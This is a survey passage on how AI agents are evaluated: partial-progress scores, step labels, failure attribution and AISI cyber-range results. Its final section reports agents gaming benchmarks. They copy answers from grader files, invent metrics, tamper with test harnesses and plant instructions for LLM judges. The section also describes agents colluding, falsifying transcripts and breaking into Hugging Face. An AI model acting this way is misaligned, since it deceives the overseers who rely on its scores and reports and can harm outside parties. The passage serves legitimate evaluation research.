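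Scoring agents by their best attempt can reverse a ranking. With a simulated expert user and eight attempts per task, GPT-4o mini had higher average progress than GPT-5, at 0.91 against 0.78. GPT-5 was less consistent, but it led by 0.97 to 0.95 on MaxProgressRate@8, which counts only the best attempt. The average matters more to a company that lets an agent act only once.

The measure also reaches its ceiling quickly. On easy airline tasks, five of the six models scored the maximum of 1.00 with an expert user. The researchers ran each of these tasks 20 times, and the best of 20 attempts is at least as good as the best of the first eight, so scores with different numbers of attempts (k) aren't comparable.

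Chong and colleagues also measure how early in the conversation an agent makes progress, which separates agents that end with the same progress. In one reminder task, Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 on this measure and GPT-5 scored 0.61, though both made the same progress overall. Mistral Nemo called tools first and asked a clarifying question afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. When an action is hard to undo, such as sending a message, GPT-5's approach would usually be better.

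### Why progress separates weak agents

A success rate hides differences between weak agents because the chance of finishing shrinks with each step a task requires. Suppose a task has nine subgoals, and an agent can attempt each one only after passing the one before. If it passes each with probability p, it finishes the task with probability p⁹. On average, it completes a fraction (p + p² + … + p⁹) ÷ 9 of the subgoals.

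| Chance of passing each subgoal | Tasks finished | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 63% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 95% |

In a test with 20 such tasks, there is a 42% chance that the two weakest agents both fail every task and tie at zero. The agent with p = 0.7 would still complete more subgoals than the one with p = 0.5 in well over 90% of such tests.

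The two strongest agents, however, differ more in success rate (28 percentage points) than in subgoal average (17 points). This fits the results on SUPER, where landmarks were most useful when nearly every agent's accuracy was close to zero.

Ma and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B completed 3.9% and 2.1% of the AgentBoard tasks, too few to say much about which was better. The models' progress rates were further apart, at 24.6% and 18.9%.

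The calculation assumes that an agent has the same chance of passing every subgoal, regardless of how it passed the earlier ones. Real agents often break this assumption, because a single missing skill can stop every run at the same place. An agent that always passes the first three subgoals and never the fourth completes 33% of them. That is more than the agent with p = 0.7 completes, even though only the p = 0.7 agent ever finishes the task.

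### Counting steps in simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how well AI can carry out cyberattacks by counting the steps an agent completes. Its experts build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in a long sequence of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps.

No model finished this range until April 2026, so the success rate before then would have been zero for every model, but the number of steps completed rose quickly. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

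AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. Its seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. By May, a newer version of the model had finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

The steps differ greatly in difficulty. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for these steps and 14 for the whole range, so the run covered 43% of the work measured by expert time. In later reports, AISI estimated 20 hours for the whole range. Weighting each step by expert time would show more accurately how much of the attack remained, though the changing estimate suggests that such weights would be rough.

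When steps must be completed in order, a model that gets stuck is also not tested on any of the later ones. Mythos Preview at first failed to finish a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary network before reaching them. The ranges also had no forbidden events, so a model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alarms. A high step count therefore did not mean that it could attack a well-defended network.

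In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and the models found routes that its designers had not placed there. Designers would find it hard to list the expected steps for a network like this.

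### Credit for tasks that never get finished

Someone who asks for a text message gains nothing if the agent only looks up the phone number. Critics can therefore object that partial credit flatters agents that never finish, and some of AgentBoard's results support them. On tasks that required looking up answers in databases, three models made almost the same progress but had very different success rates:

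| Model | Progress rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6% | 36.7% |

A progress rate of about 50% clearly did not show whether a model could finish. Some failures on tool tasks may have been due only to a missed formal step. Ma and colleagues note that another model, CodeLlama 34B, often failed to issue the final "finish" command, which lowered its success rate but not its progress rate. They do not say whether Llama 2 70B had the same problem.

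TheAgentCompany's bonus for finishing a task reduces how much partial credit inflates scores, but it still combines completion and partial progress in one number. Suppose one agent completes 40% of its tasks and earns no points on the rest, while another earns 80% of the points on every task but never finishes one. Both score 40%. A company that wants to hand over whole tasks could use the first agent, but would have to finish every task itself with the second.

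Publishing the two results separately avoids this. In *WebArena-Pro*, the partial score never changes the success rate, so readers can see how much an agent got done and how often it finished. For the cyber ranges, partial progress matters in itself, because a government wants warning before a model can carry out the whole attack, and a human attacker might take over where the model stopped. For an agent that works unsupervised, the success rate should come first.

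Partial credit is also misleading when agents can earn a lot of it by doing very little. On AgentBoard's online shopping tasks, Llama 2 13B had a progress rate of 63.5% and a success rate of 10.8%. GPT-4, which succeeded more than three times as often, had a progress rate of 76.5%. An evaluator can check for this problem by scoring an agent that picks products at random. If that agent also gets around 60%, only the points above that level are evidence of ability.

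## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

A progress score shows how far an agent got, but a developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know which action spoiled the run. The first failed check can help locate that action when the mistake takes effect at once, as when a missing package stops an installation, but not when the mistake causes no error message and does its damage later.

Suppose an agent loads a dataset at step 6 and picks the wrong column as the labels. The program reports that loading is complete, training finishes, and the evaluation script crashes at step 20 because the labels make no sense. The first missing landmark is the evaluation score, but the mistake came 14 steps earlier, at a step where the agent did reach the landmark. An agent can also skip a landmark harmlessly by taking another route, so the first missing landmark may come before the mistake as well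 as after it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates two meanings of "where the run went wrong". The origin is the earliest step at which the task's state deviated in a way that led to the failure. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. In the example, the origin is step 6. If the agent displayed the first rows of data at step 9 and overlooked the error, a correction at step 9 would also have saved the run.

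### Milestones in coding runs

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested how much milestones reveal about coding agents. They collected 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, using five combinations of harness and model. Each task has a reference solution, so a program can check whether the agent reached the files that needed changing. The program records five milestones using fixed rules, without an LLM judge. The milestones need not occur in order, so they are more like SUPER's landmarks than ToolSandbox's milestones.

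| Milestone | Share of tasks on which agents reached it |
|---|---|
| M1: read a file that the reference solution changes | 97.8–99.8% |
| M2: edited such a file | 91.8–95.8% |
| M3: edited all such files | 82.2–86.2% |
| M4: ran a validation command that passed | 1.4–4.4% |
| M5: read or searched a relevant file, or ran a validation command | 99.8–100% |

The ranges cover the five combinations, which solved between 64.2% and 78.4% of the tasks. A developer learns almost nothing from M1 and M5, because nearly every run reaches them. Most runs succeeded without reaching M4, but the program probably failed to recognise many passing tests, since it found validation commands near the end of more than a third of runs.

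M3 is more informative, but it still misses many failures. The weakest combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, edited all the right files in 82.2% of tasks and solved 64.2%. At least half of its failed runs, or 18% of all its runs, therefore edited all the right files, and no milestone marks where those runs went wrong.

Shu and colleagues also compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task to find where they differed. The choice of files was too coarse a clue. When GPT-5.4 failed in one harness and succeeded in the other, the two runs differed noticeably in their files 95% of the time, but the figure was 93% when the comparison was not limited to failed runs.

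The choice of function within a file was more useful. Between 17% and 52% of failed runs, depending on the combinations compared, worked on different functions from the successful run. The median first departure came about 20 steps before the end of the failed run, which leaves time to intervene. In the other failed runs, the agent chose much the same functions and presumably wrote the wrong fix.

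The most reliable warning sign was a "search loop", meaning at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. It occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. It was twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, so part of the difference reflects task difficulty. Because the pattern is also common in successful runs, a developer cannot use it to diagnose a single run. Shu and colleagues accept this limit and describe their method as a way to choose runs for inspection.

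### Four questions about every step

Milestones sample a run at a few points. Labelling every step is more thorough. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, does this for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Its predecessor, OSWorld, checks the final state of the computer.

*OSWorld-Pro* has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet containing a chart, a written report, and a slide presentation that reuses the chart. A language model listed the subgoals for each task, and people corrected the lists. They dropped any task whose subgoals did not depend on one another, such as opening a video and then an unrelated document.

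Annotators then went through recorded runs, which averaged 55 steps, and answered four questions about each step:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Does the step make observable progress towards it?
4. Does the step complete it for the first time?

Suppose the subgoal is to add a slide at the end of a presentation, and the agent clicks the "New Slide" button. The step counts as progress if the click creates a slide, and as completion only if it is the required slide. Rechecking finished work does not normally count as progress. If an application bug or a missing file blocks the subgoal, the answers to the last two questions must be "no".

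The annotation produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 16 hours per task. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers, and sent the task back if the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps. Agreement before discussion was high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for the targeted subgoal, 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility.

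People could not repeat this labelling for every new model, so an LLM judge was used instead. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads a whole run at once, sometimes including hundreds of screenshots, and costs about 80 cents per run. It agreed with the human labels in 94.1% of cases on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for the independent reviewers.

The judge did much worse on two of the four questions. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights rare and common answers equally.

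| Question | Independent reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |

A judge that called every subgoal feasible would score about 46 on the second question, so GPT-5.6 Sol scored closer to that than to the reviewers. People marked the subgoal as infeasible at 15.3% of steps, and the judge did so at 5.1%. Giving the judge more time to reason made its judgements more optimistic. Wang and colleagues suggest that these questions are more subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and code that adds both a feature and a bug may or may not count as progress.

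The benchmark's main score mostly avoids this weakness, because people decide which subgoals are feasible and the judge decides only which ones the agent completed. A run succeeds if the agent completed every feasible subgoal. But if the judge is right about each of nine subgoals 94.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it makes at least one error in about 43% of tasks. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, and many would not change the overall verdict. Even so, with one run per task, the differences among the top six models, which scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, are too small to rank them.

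### Weaknesses behind similar scores

The step labels show which kinds of action a model handles badly. For each model, Wang and colleagues calculated how often a click, a drag or a keystroke made progress towards a feasible subgoal. Clicks made progress 39% of the time for Minimax M3 and 42% for Kimi K3, compared with 83% to 93% for the Claude, GPT-5.6 and Gemini models. In one run, Minimax M3 kept missing the button to close a window.

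Minimax M3 made progress with 78% of its keyboard actions, so it mainly has trouble pointing at the right place. Kimi K3 made progress with only 55% of its keyboard actions, which suggests a more general problem. A developer would probably fix the two models differently, but could not tell this from their success rates of 29% and 39%.

A change between two versions of Claude was even harder to see from completion rates. Opus 4.7 completed 76.7% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 77.7%, a difference well within chance. Yet the share of dragging and pointer-moving actions that made progress rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the newer model on pointer control. The exact progress percentages are uncertain because the judge is less reliable at assessing progress, but judging error alone is unlikely to explain a 33-point increase unless the judge's errors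 differed between the two models.

Some runs that completed every subgoal still contained long stretches of useless activity. In one, Claude Opus 5 got stuck several times, once spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A final score would count this run as a full success. Models also differed in how long they pursued impossible subgoals. Opus 5 spent 9.5 steps per subgoal and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

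Scores on *OSWorld-Pro* are lower than on OSWorld. Claude Opus 5 fell from 83.4% on OSWorld to 75.7% on the new benchmark, and Minimax M3 fell from 75.2% to 28.9%. But the new tasks are also longer, use an average of 3.45 applications instead of 1.34, and include unfamiliar versions of Linux. The lower scores therefore don't establish that process scoring exposed failures OSWorld had missed. To measure the effect of process scoring, researchers would have to apply both scoring methods to the same runs.

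### Judging individual tool calls

Steps taken by agents that use search engines, databases and other tools need a different kind of label, because an unproductive step may still have been reasonable. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels a step +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful.

Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, which ranged from questions that need several searches to customer service. A mistaken step gets −1, and so does every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. For example, if the agent misreads a search result at step 3 and uses the wrong fact in steps 4 and 5, all three steps get −1. This is less strict than the rule in Uesato and colleagues' work on mathematics,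 which marks everything after the first major mistake as incorrect.

The two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. A separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without these suggestions and agreed with the original labels 84.1% of the time, so the influence was probably modest.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its reasoning mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. Judges tended to be too generous and often confused neutral steps with correct or wrong ones. Fan and colleagues explain that a search may prove useful only several steps later, so the step alone does not contain enough information to judge it.

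The share of correct steps is a poor way to compare agents. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make many mistakes. A stronger agent that kept trying after an error would get more −1 labels.

Step labels helped in choosing between runs. Fan and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight runs for each task in GAIA, a set of research questions. When the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 judged runs by outcome alone, it chose correctly 56.6% of the time. When it first selected the runs that seemed successful and then compared their steps, its accuracy rose to 64.2%. These percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, which would make the gain only four tasks.

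*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) puts an agent in the middle of a faulty run and tests whether it can find the error and recover, whereas the judge in *AgentProcessBench* only observes. Each of the 10,626 cases contains a plan structured as a graph, where some tool calls can run in parallel and others must wait for earlier results. The cases cover 14 types of error, such as a missing argument, a wrong tool or a dependency that the plan leaves out. Some cases come from real runs, and the researchers made others by inserting errors into correct runs.

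The cases have two levels of difficulty. At level 1, the error occurred in the most recent round. At level 2, an error has gone unnoticed for several rounds or more errors have followed it, so the first visible failure is a bad guide to the cause. The agent has to write a diagnosis and a new plan. Guan and colleagues score the structure of the plan, the diagnosis and the quality of the repair, each on five points. An LLM judge scores most of these and matched the human score exactly 81% of the time.

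Nearly every agent finished the task in the end, but their process scores were much lower.

| Model | Tasks finished, level 1 | Process score, level 1 | Process score, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.8% | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% | 60.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 42.0 | 36.9 |

Completion rates differed by less than six points, while process scores differed by 27. Redundant tool calls were the hardest errors to diagnose for both GPT-4o mini and the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash. A redundant call returns a sensible result and causes no failure, so nothing draws the agent's attention to it. *SUPER* found the same pattern in research code, where agents did better when an error message showed them what to fix.

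An agent can get a low process score in *ParaRecover* and still give the user a good result, because several of the points reward efficiency. One point is the smallest possible number of rounds divided by the number the agent took, so an agent that takes six rounds when three would do gets half a point. The tools are also simulated. In real use, a needless search costs a little money, but a needless payment could be serious, and the benchmark's average does not distinguish between them.

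### Naming the decisive step

Research on failure attribution asks a judge to name the one step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem its usual form. They studied teams of agents, so the judge must name the responsible agent as well as the step. An error by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success:

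Δ(i, t) = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The definition assumes that every action after the corrected step is also corrected. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, because correcting it also removes every later mistake.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and judging what would have happened with a correction. Nobody checked these judgements by replaying the runs. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and settled these cases by discussion.

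Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three ways of finding the error: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it thought contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

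The methods were more useful when applied to many runs together. For one team of agents, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. That may be enough for a developer deciding which part of a system to improve.

Results on Who&When have since improved only slightly. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the runs have at most ten steps and a margin of three steps either way covers much of the run.

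Low scores might also come from the labels, since several steps can be reasonable answers. People agree fairly well after careful training. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators traced failures of computer-use agents backwards from the final symptom to the earliest mistake that caused it, and chose the same step in 85.8% of cases. For coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78. Even so, when *LongRCA Bench* (2026) compared six methods on long runs, their ranking depended on which annotator's labels the researchers used, although the leading method changed less.

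Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by creating failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed, so the inserted error is known to have caused the failure. Real failures often involve several mistakes that add up, so a judge that is good at spotting one planted error may do worse on them.

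### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a diagnosis by restoring the environment to its state just before the step that a judge identified as the error, carrying out the judge's replacement action, and letting the original agent continue. If the agent now succeeds, the diagnosis was useful, even if it differs from an annotator's label.

The agent might also have succeeded on a second try without any help. To allow for this, Canale and Soulis repeat the agent's original action from the same point and subtract the resulting success rate:

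causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

They run five continuations of each kind. The 62 failed runs come from small models working in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models diagnosed the run:

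| Step named | Replacement action | Number of models | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a better email | 9 | +60 to +80 points |
| 34 | Look up an order first | 3 | +20 to +60 points |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 1 | −60 points |

Correcting either step 34 or step 43 could save the run, so no single step was decisive. A benchmark that accepted only one step as the correct answer would have marked the other wrong. The result at step 34 also depended on which order the agent looked up, so naming the right step was not enough.

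Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair over all 62 runs, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant. Pairs of models chose the same step in 62% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if models had been scored by how often they chose the most popular step, but it ranked eighth for causal repair. The two rankings were only loosely correlated (0.43).

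Replay also exposes the shortcut of always naming the last step as the error. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that this guess is correct 67% to 96% of the time on earlier collections. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when the researchers forced it to correct the last step.

The method requires an environment that can be restored exactly, which rules out most live websites. It also allows only one replacement action, and five of the 62 runs could not be repaired that way by any model. Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can succeed without identifying the earliest cause.

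### When every attempt to recover fails

Replay also lets evaluators compare ways of recovering from a failure, such as retrying the step, checking the work so far or handing the task to another agent. They can try each option several times from the same point. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result may not be dependable even when separate rounds of testing keep producing the same winner.

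If every option fails in two successive rounds, they all tie for best with a score of zero both times, and the rounds agree perfectly. The researchers tested three GPT-5.6 models on 12 failed command-line tasks. With one try per option, the winners for GPT-5.6 Luna agreed in 85.4% of comparisons, but in every comparison that agreed, all the options had failed. The winning options succeeded only 1.4% of the time in new tests.

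More than half of the 864 attempts broke down because the model did not follow the test's protocol, so the low success rate partly reflects this setup. The mathematical problem is more general. Suppose two options succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and compare them with two others that succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If an evaluator tries each option once, the possible results are:

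| Result | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first option succeeds | 18% | 18% |
| Only the second option succeeds | 8% | 8% |
| Both succeed | 72% | 2% |
| Both fail | 2% | 72% |

An evaluator who records only the winner sees a tie 74% of the time in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Xu and colleagues prove that repeating the test does not help, because the two cases produce the same pattern of winners over any number of repeats. The evaluator also needs the overall success rate to distinguish them.

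Models and recovery options selected by agreement succeeded in 1.3% of new attempts, compared with 6.5% for those selected by average result. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement together with the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the chosen option's success rate in new tests and the average success rate of all the options. Evaluators already have the data for all four.

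## How agents get benchmark scores without doing the task

An agent can pass a benchmark task without doing it by finding a copy of the answer, satisfying a weak test, influencing the grader or misleading an LLM judge. Developers usually miss these passes because they look for the step that went wrong only when the grader has marked a run as a failure.

### Four routes to a gamed pass

Many reference solutions are online, and some benchmarks leave the answer inside the agent's environment. SWE-bench gives the agent a copy of a real code repository, whose history can include the fix that its maintainers eventually made. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4%, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from this history, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

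*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests what agents do when such a shortcut is available. In one task, the agent has to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls without the shortcut. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's answer file, and copied the answers in two calls.

A weak test accepts work that only resembles a solution. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent has to prepare data, train a model and report its performance. The submission check confirms that the report contains three numbers and that a model file exists, but it never loads the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the check, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file. A second, hidden grader recomputed the results and detected the fabrication. Coding agents can similarly write a program that returns the expected outputs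 for the visible test cases but cannot handle any others.

An agent that can influence the grader doesn't even need a plausible answer. Many benchmarks run their tests in the software environment where the agent has just worked. SWE-bench restores the official test files first but keeps other files that the agent created, and Wang and colleagues show that one short file can make the testing software report every test as passed. Other graders execute code that the agent submits, or rely on a message that the agent's program printed, a weakness shared by landmark checks like SUPER's.

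An agent can mislead an LLM judge by putting instructions to the judge in its output. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) cites an extreme case from AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares chatbots' answers. A program that gave the same reply to every question scored 86.5% by exploiting the template of the judge's prompt. A judge that reads a whole trajectory sees far more of the agent's text, so the agent has more places to plant such instructions.

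### What a deliberate attack can achieve

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley built an automated attacker called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list the flaws and write an attack that earns the highest possible score without solving any task. The attack must go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during a test.

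BenchJack found a working attack on all ten benchmarks that the team chose, and reached near-perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, the tasks were too varied for one attack to cover them all. It also reported 219 separate flaws in eight classes. Seven of the classes fit the four routes above:

| Route | Classes of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Answers within the agent's reach | 2 |
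| Weak test | Loose text matching; gaps in the scoring logic | 2 |
| Influence on the grader | Shared environment; grader runs the agent's code; grader trusts output that the agent can alter | 8 |
| Misled judge | Instructions to the LLM judge | 0 |

MLE-Bench and WebArena appear in both of the first two rows. The eighth class, excessive permissions, makes the other attacks easier but was not a major flaw by itself on any of the ten benchmarks. Few of them use an LLM judge, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that judges are safe.

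The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easily an agent could game it. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens that each affect a single task.

These results show that agents can get high scores without doing the task, but they don't measure how often agents do so. BenchJack was designed only to attack benchmarks, and it could study the grader's code in advance. An agent given an ordinary task is not told to attack the benchmark, may never see the grader and may be able to do the task properly. BenchJack's near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified does not imply that other agents cheated to get their scores there.

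### How often agents cheat

Evaluators have to inspect agents' runs to find out what they do without encouragement to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, an AI security company, ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program. The tasks come from past competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them.

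Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, which gave 1,518 runs. An LLM judge read each run, a program searched for signs of cheating that the judge had overlooked, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. One model took almost no actions under the standard instructions, so the researchers excluded those 23 runs.

| Instruction about cheating | Runs with a cheating attempt | Passes | Passes with cheating | Clean passes |
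|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 |
| Standard: asks for a legitimate solution and forbids looking up the answer | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 |
| Severe: lists forbidden actions and threatens automatic failure | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 |

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models Dreadnode tested cheated at least once, and they searched the web for the solution in 161 of the 167 runs with cheating. BenchJack's attacks mostly exploited the grader. The difference makes sense because Dreadnode's agents had a search tool, and the harness checked their answers outside the environment where they worked.

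The agents were also allowed to use the search tool in these runs, so looking up a solution broke no stated rule. It still counts as cheating under NIST's definition, which depends on the evaluator's intent.

Kouremetis and colleagues probably overstate how much cheating inflated the scores. They attribute to cheating the whole gap between the average pass rate (41.5%) and the rate of clean passes (26.1%), about 15 percentage points. If the models had needed to cheat for all 78 passes in which they cheated, deterring them should have removed most of those passes. But the severe instruction against cheating reduced total passes by only 25, and clean passes rose by 42. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without an instruction, cheating on 11 of them, and passed 20 under the standard instruction without cheating. Clean passes made up 36.0% and 34.4% of runs under the two instructions, so the real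 inflation was probably closer to six or seven percentage points than to 15.

### Why the rates differ

The Meerkat audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, published in April 2026, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. An earlier NIST audit had found it in about 0.3% of Cybench logs.

One reason Kouremetis and colleagues give is that they counted failed attempts to cheat. This affects the 33.0% figure, which covers all runs, but it can't explain the gap between 37.1% and 3.4%, because both figures cover only passing runs.

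Dreadnode's other reasons are more convincing. It counted a web search as cheating if the query named the competition or asked for a solution, even if the agent found nothing useful. It also counted searches of the agent's own environment for the flag, whereas Meerkat counted confirmed cases. Instructions also matter, since other evaluators may by default tell agents not to cheat. With the severe instruction, cheating in Dreadnode's own passes fell to 5.9%, not far from Meerkat's figure. The audits also covered different models.

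The choice of tasks can matter just as much. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% on research-engineering tasks, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. Thaman tested 13 mostly older models without internet access and found rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

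Gray Swan wrote its own scenarios for the tracker, set in 11 environments, and defines reward hacking broadly, so a rate of 62.8% doesn't mean that 62.8% of a model's passes on other benchmarks are false. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is harmful, but it has little in common with looking up the answer to a Cybench task.

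More capable models do not seem to cheat more. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's clean passes and its attempts to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear trend by capability. AISI concludes that how developers train a model has a large influence on cheating, and the wide range in Gray Swan's results fits this explanation.

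Agents may also cheat more when they have little chance of succeeding honestly. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. AISI once misconfigured a task so that no agent could solve it. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Broken tasks in a benchmark may therefore cause some of the cheating it records.

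### Agents that cheat together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared system for installing software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Large groups of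 agents then looked for ways to replace the program under attack, falsify the logs or tamper with the grading. The break-in grew out of this work and seems to have been meant more to learn how the grader worked than to steal answers. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. These figures are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI to analyse the material. Expecting a process check did not make these agents give up on cheating, and it led many of them to attack the records that the check would use.

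Cheating can also spread when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

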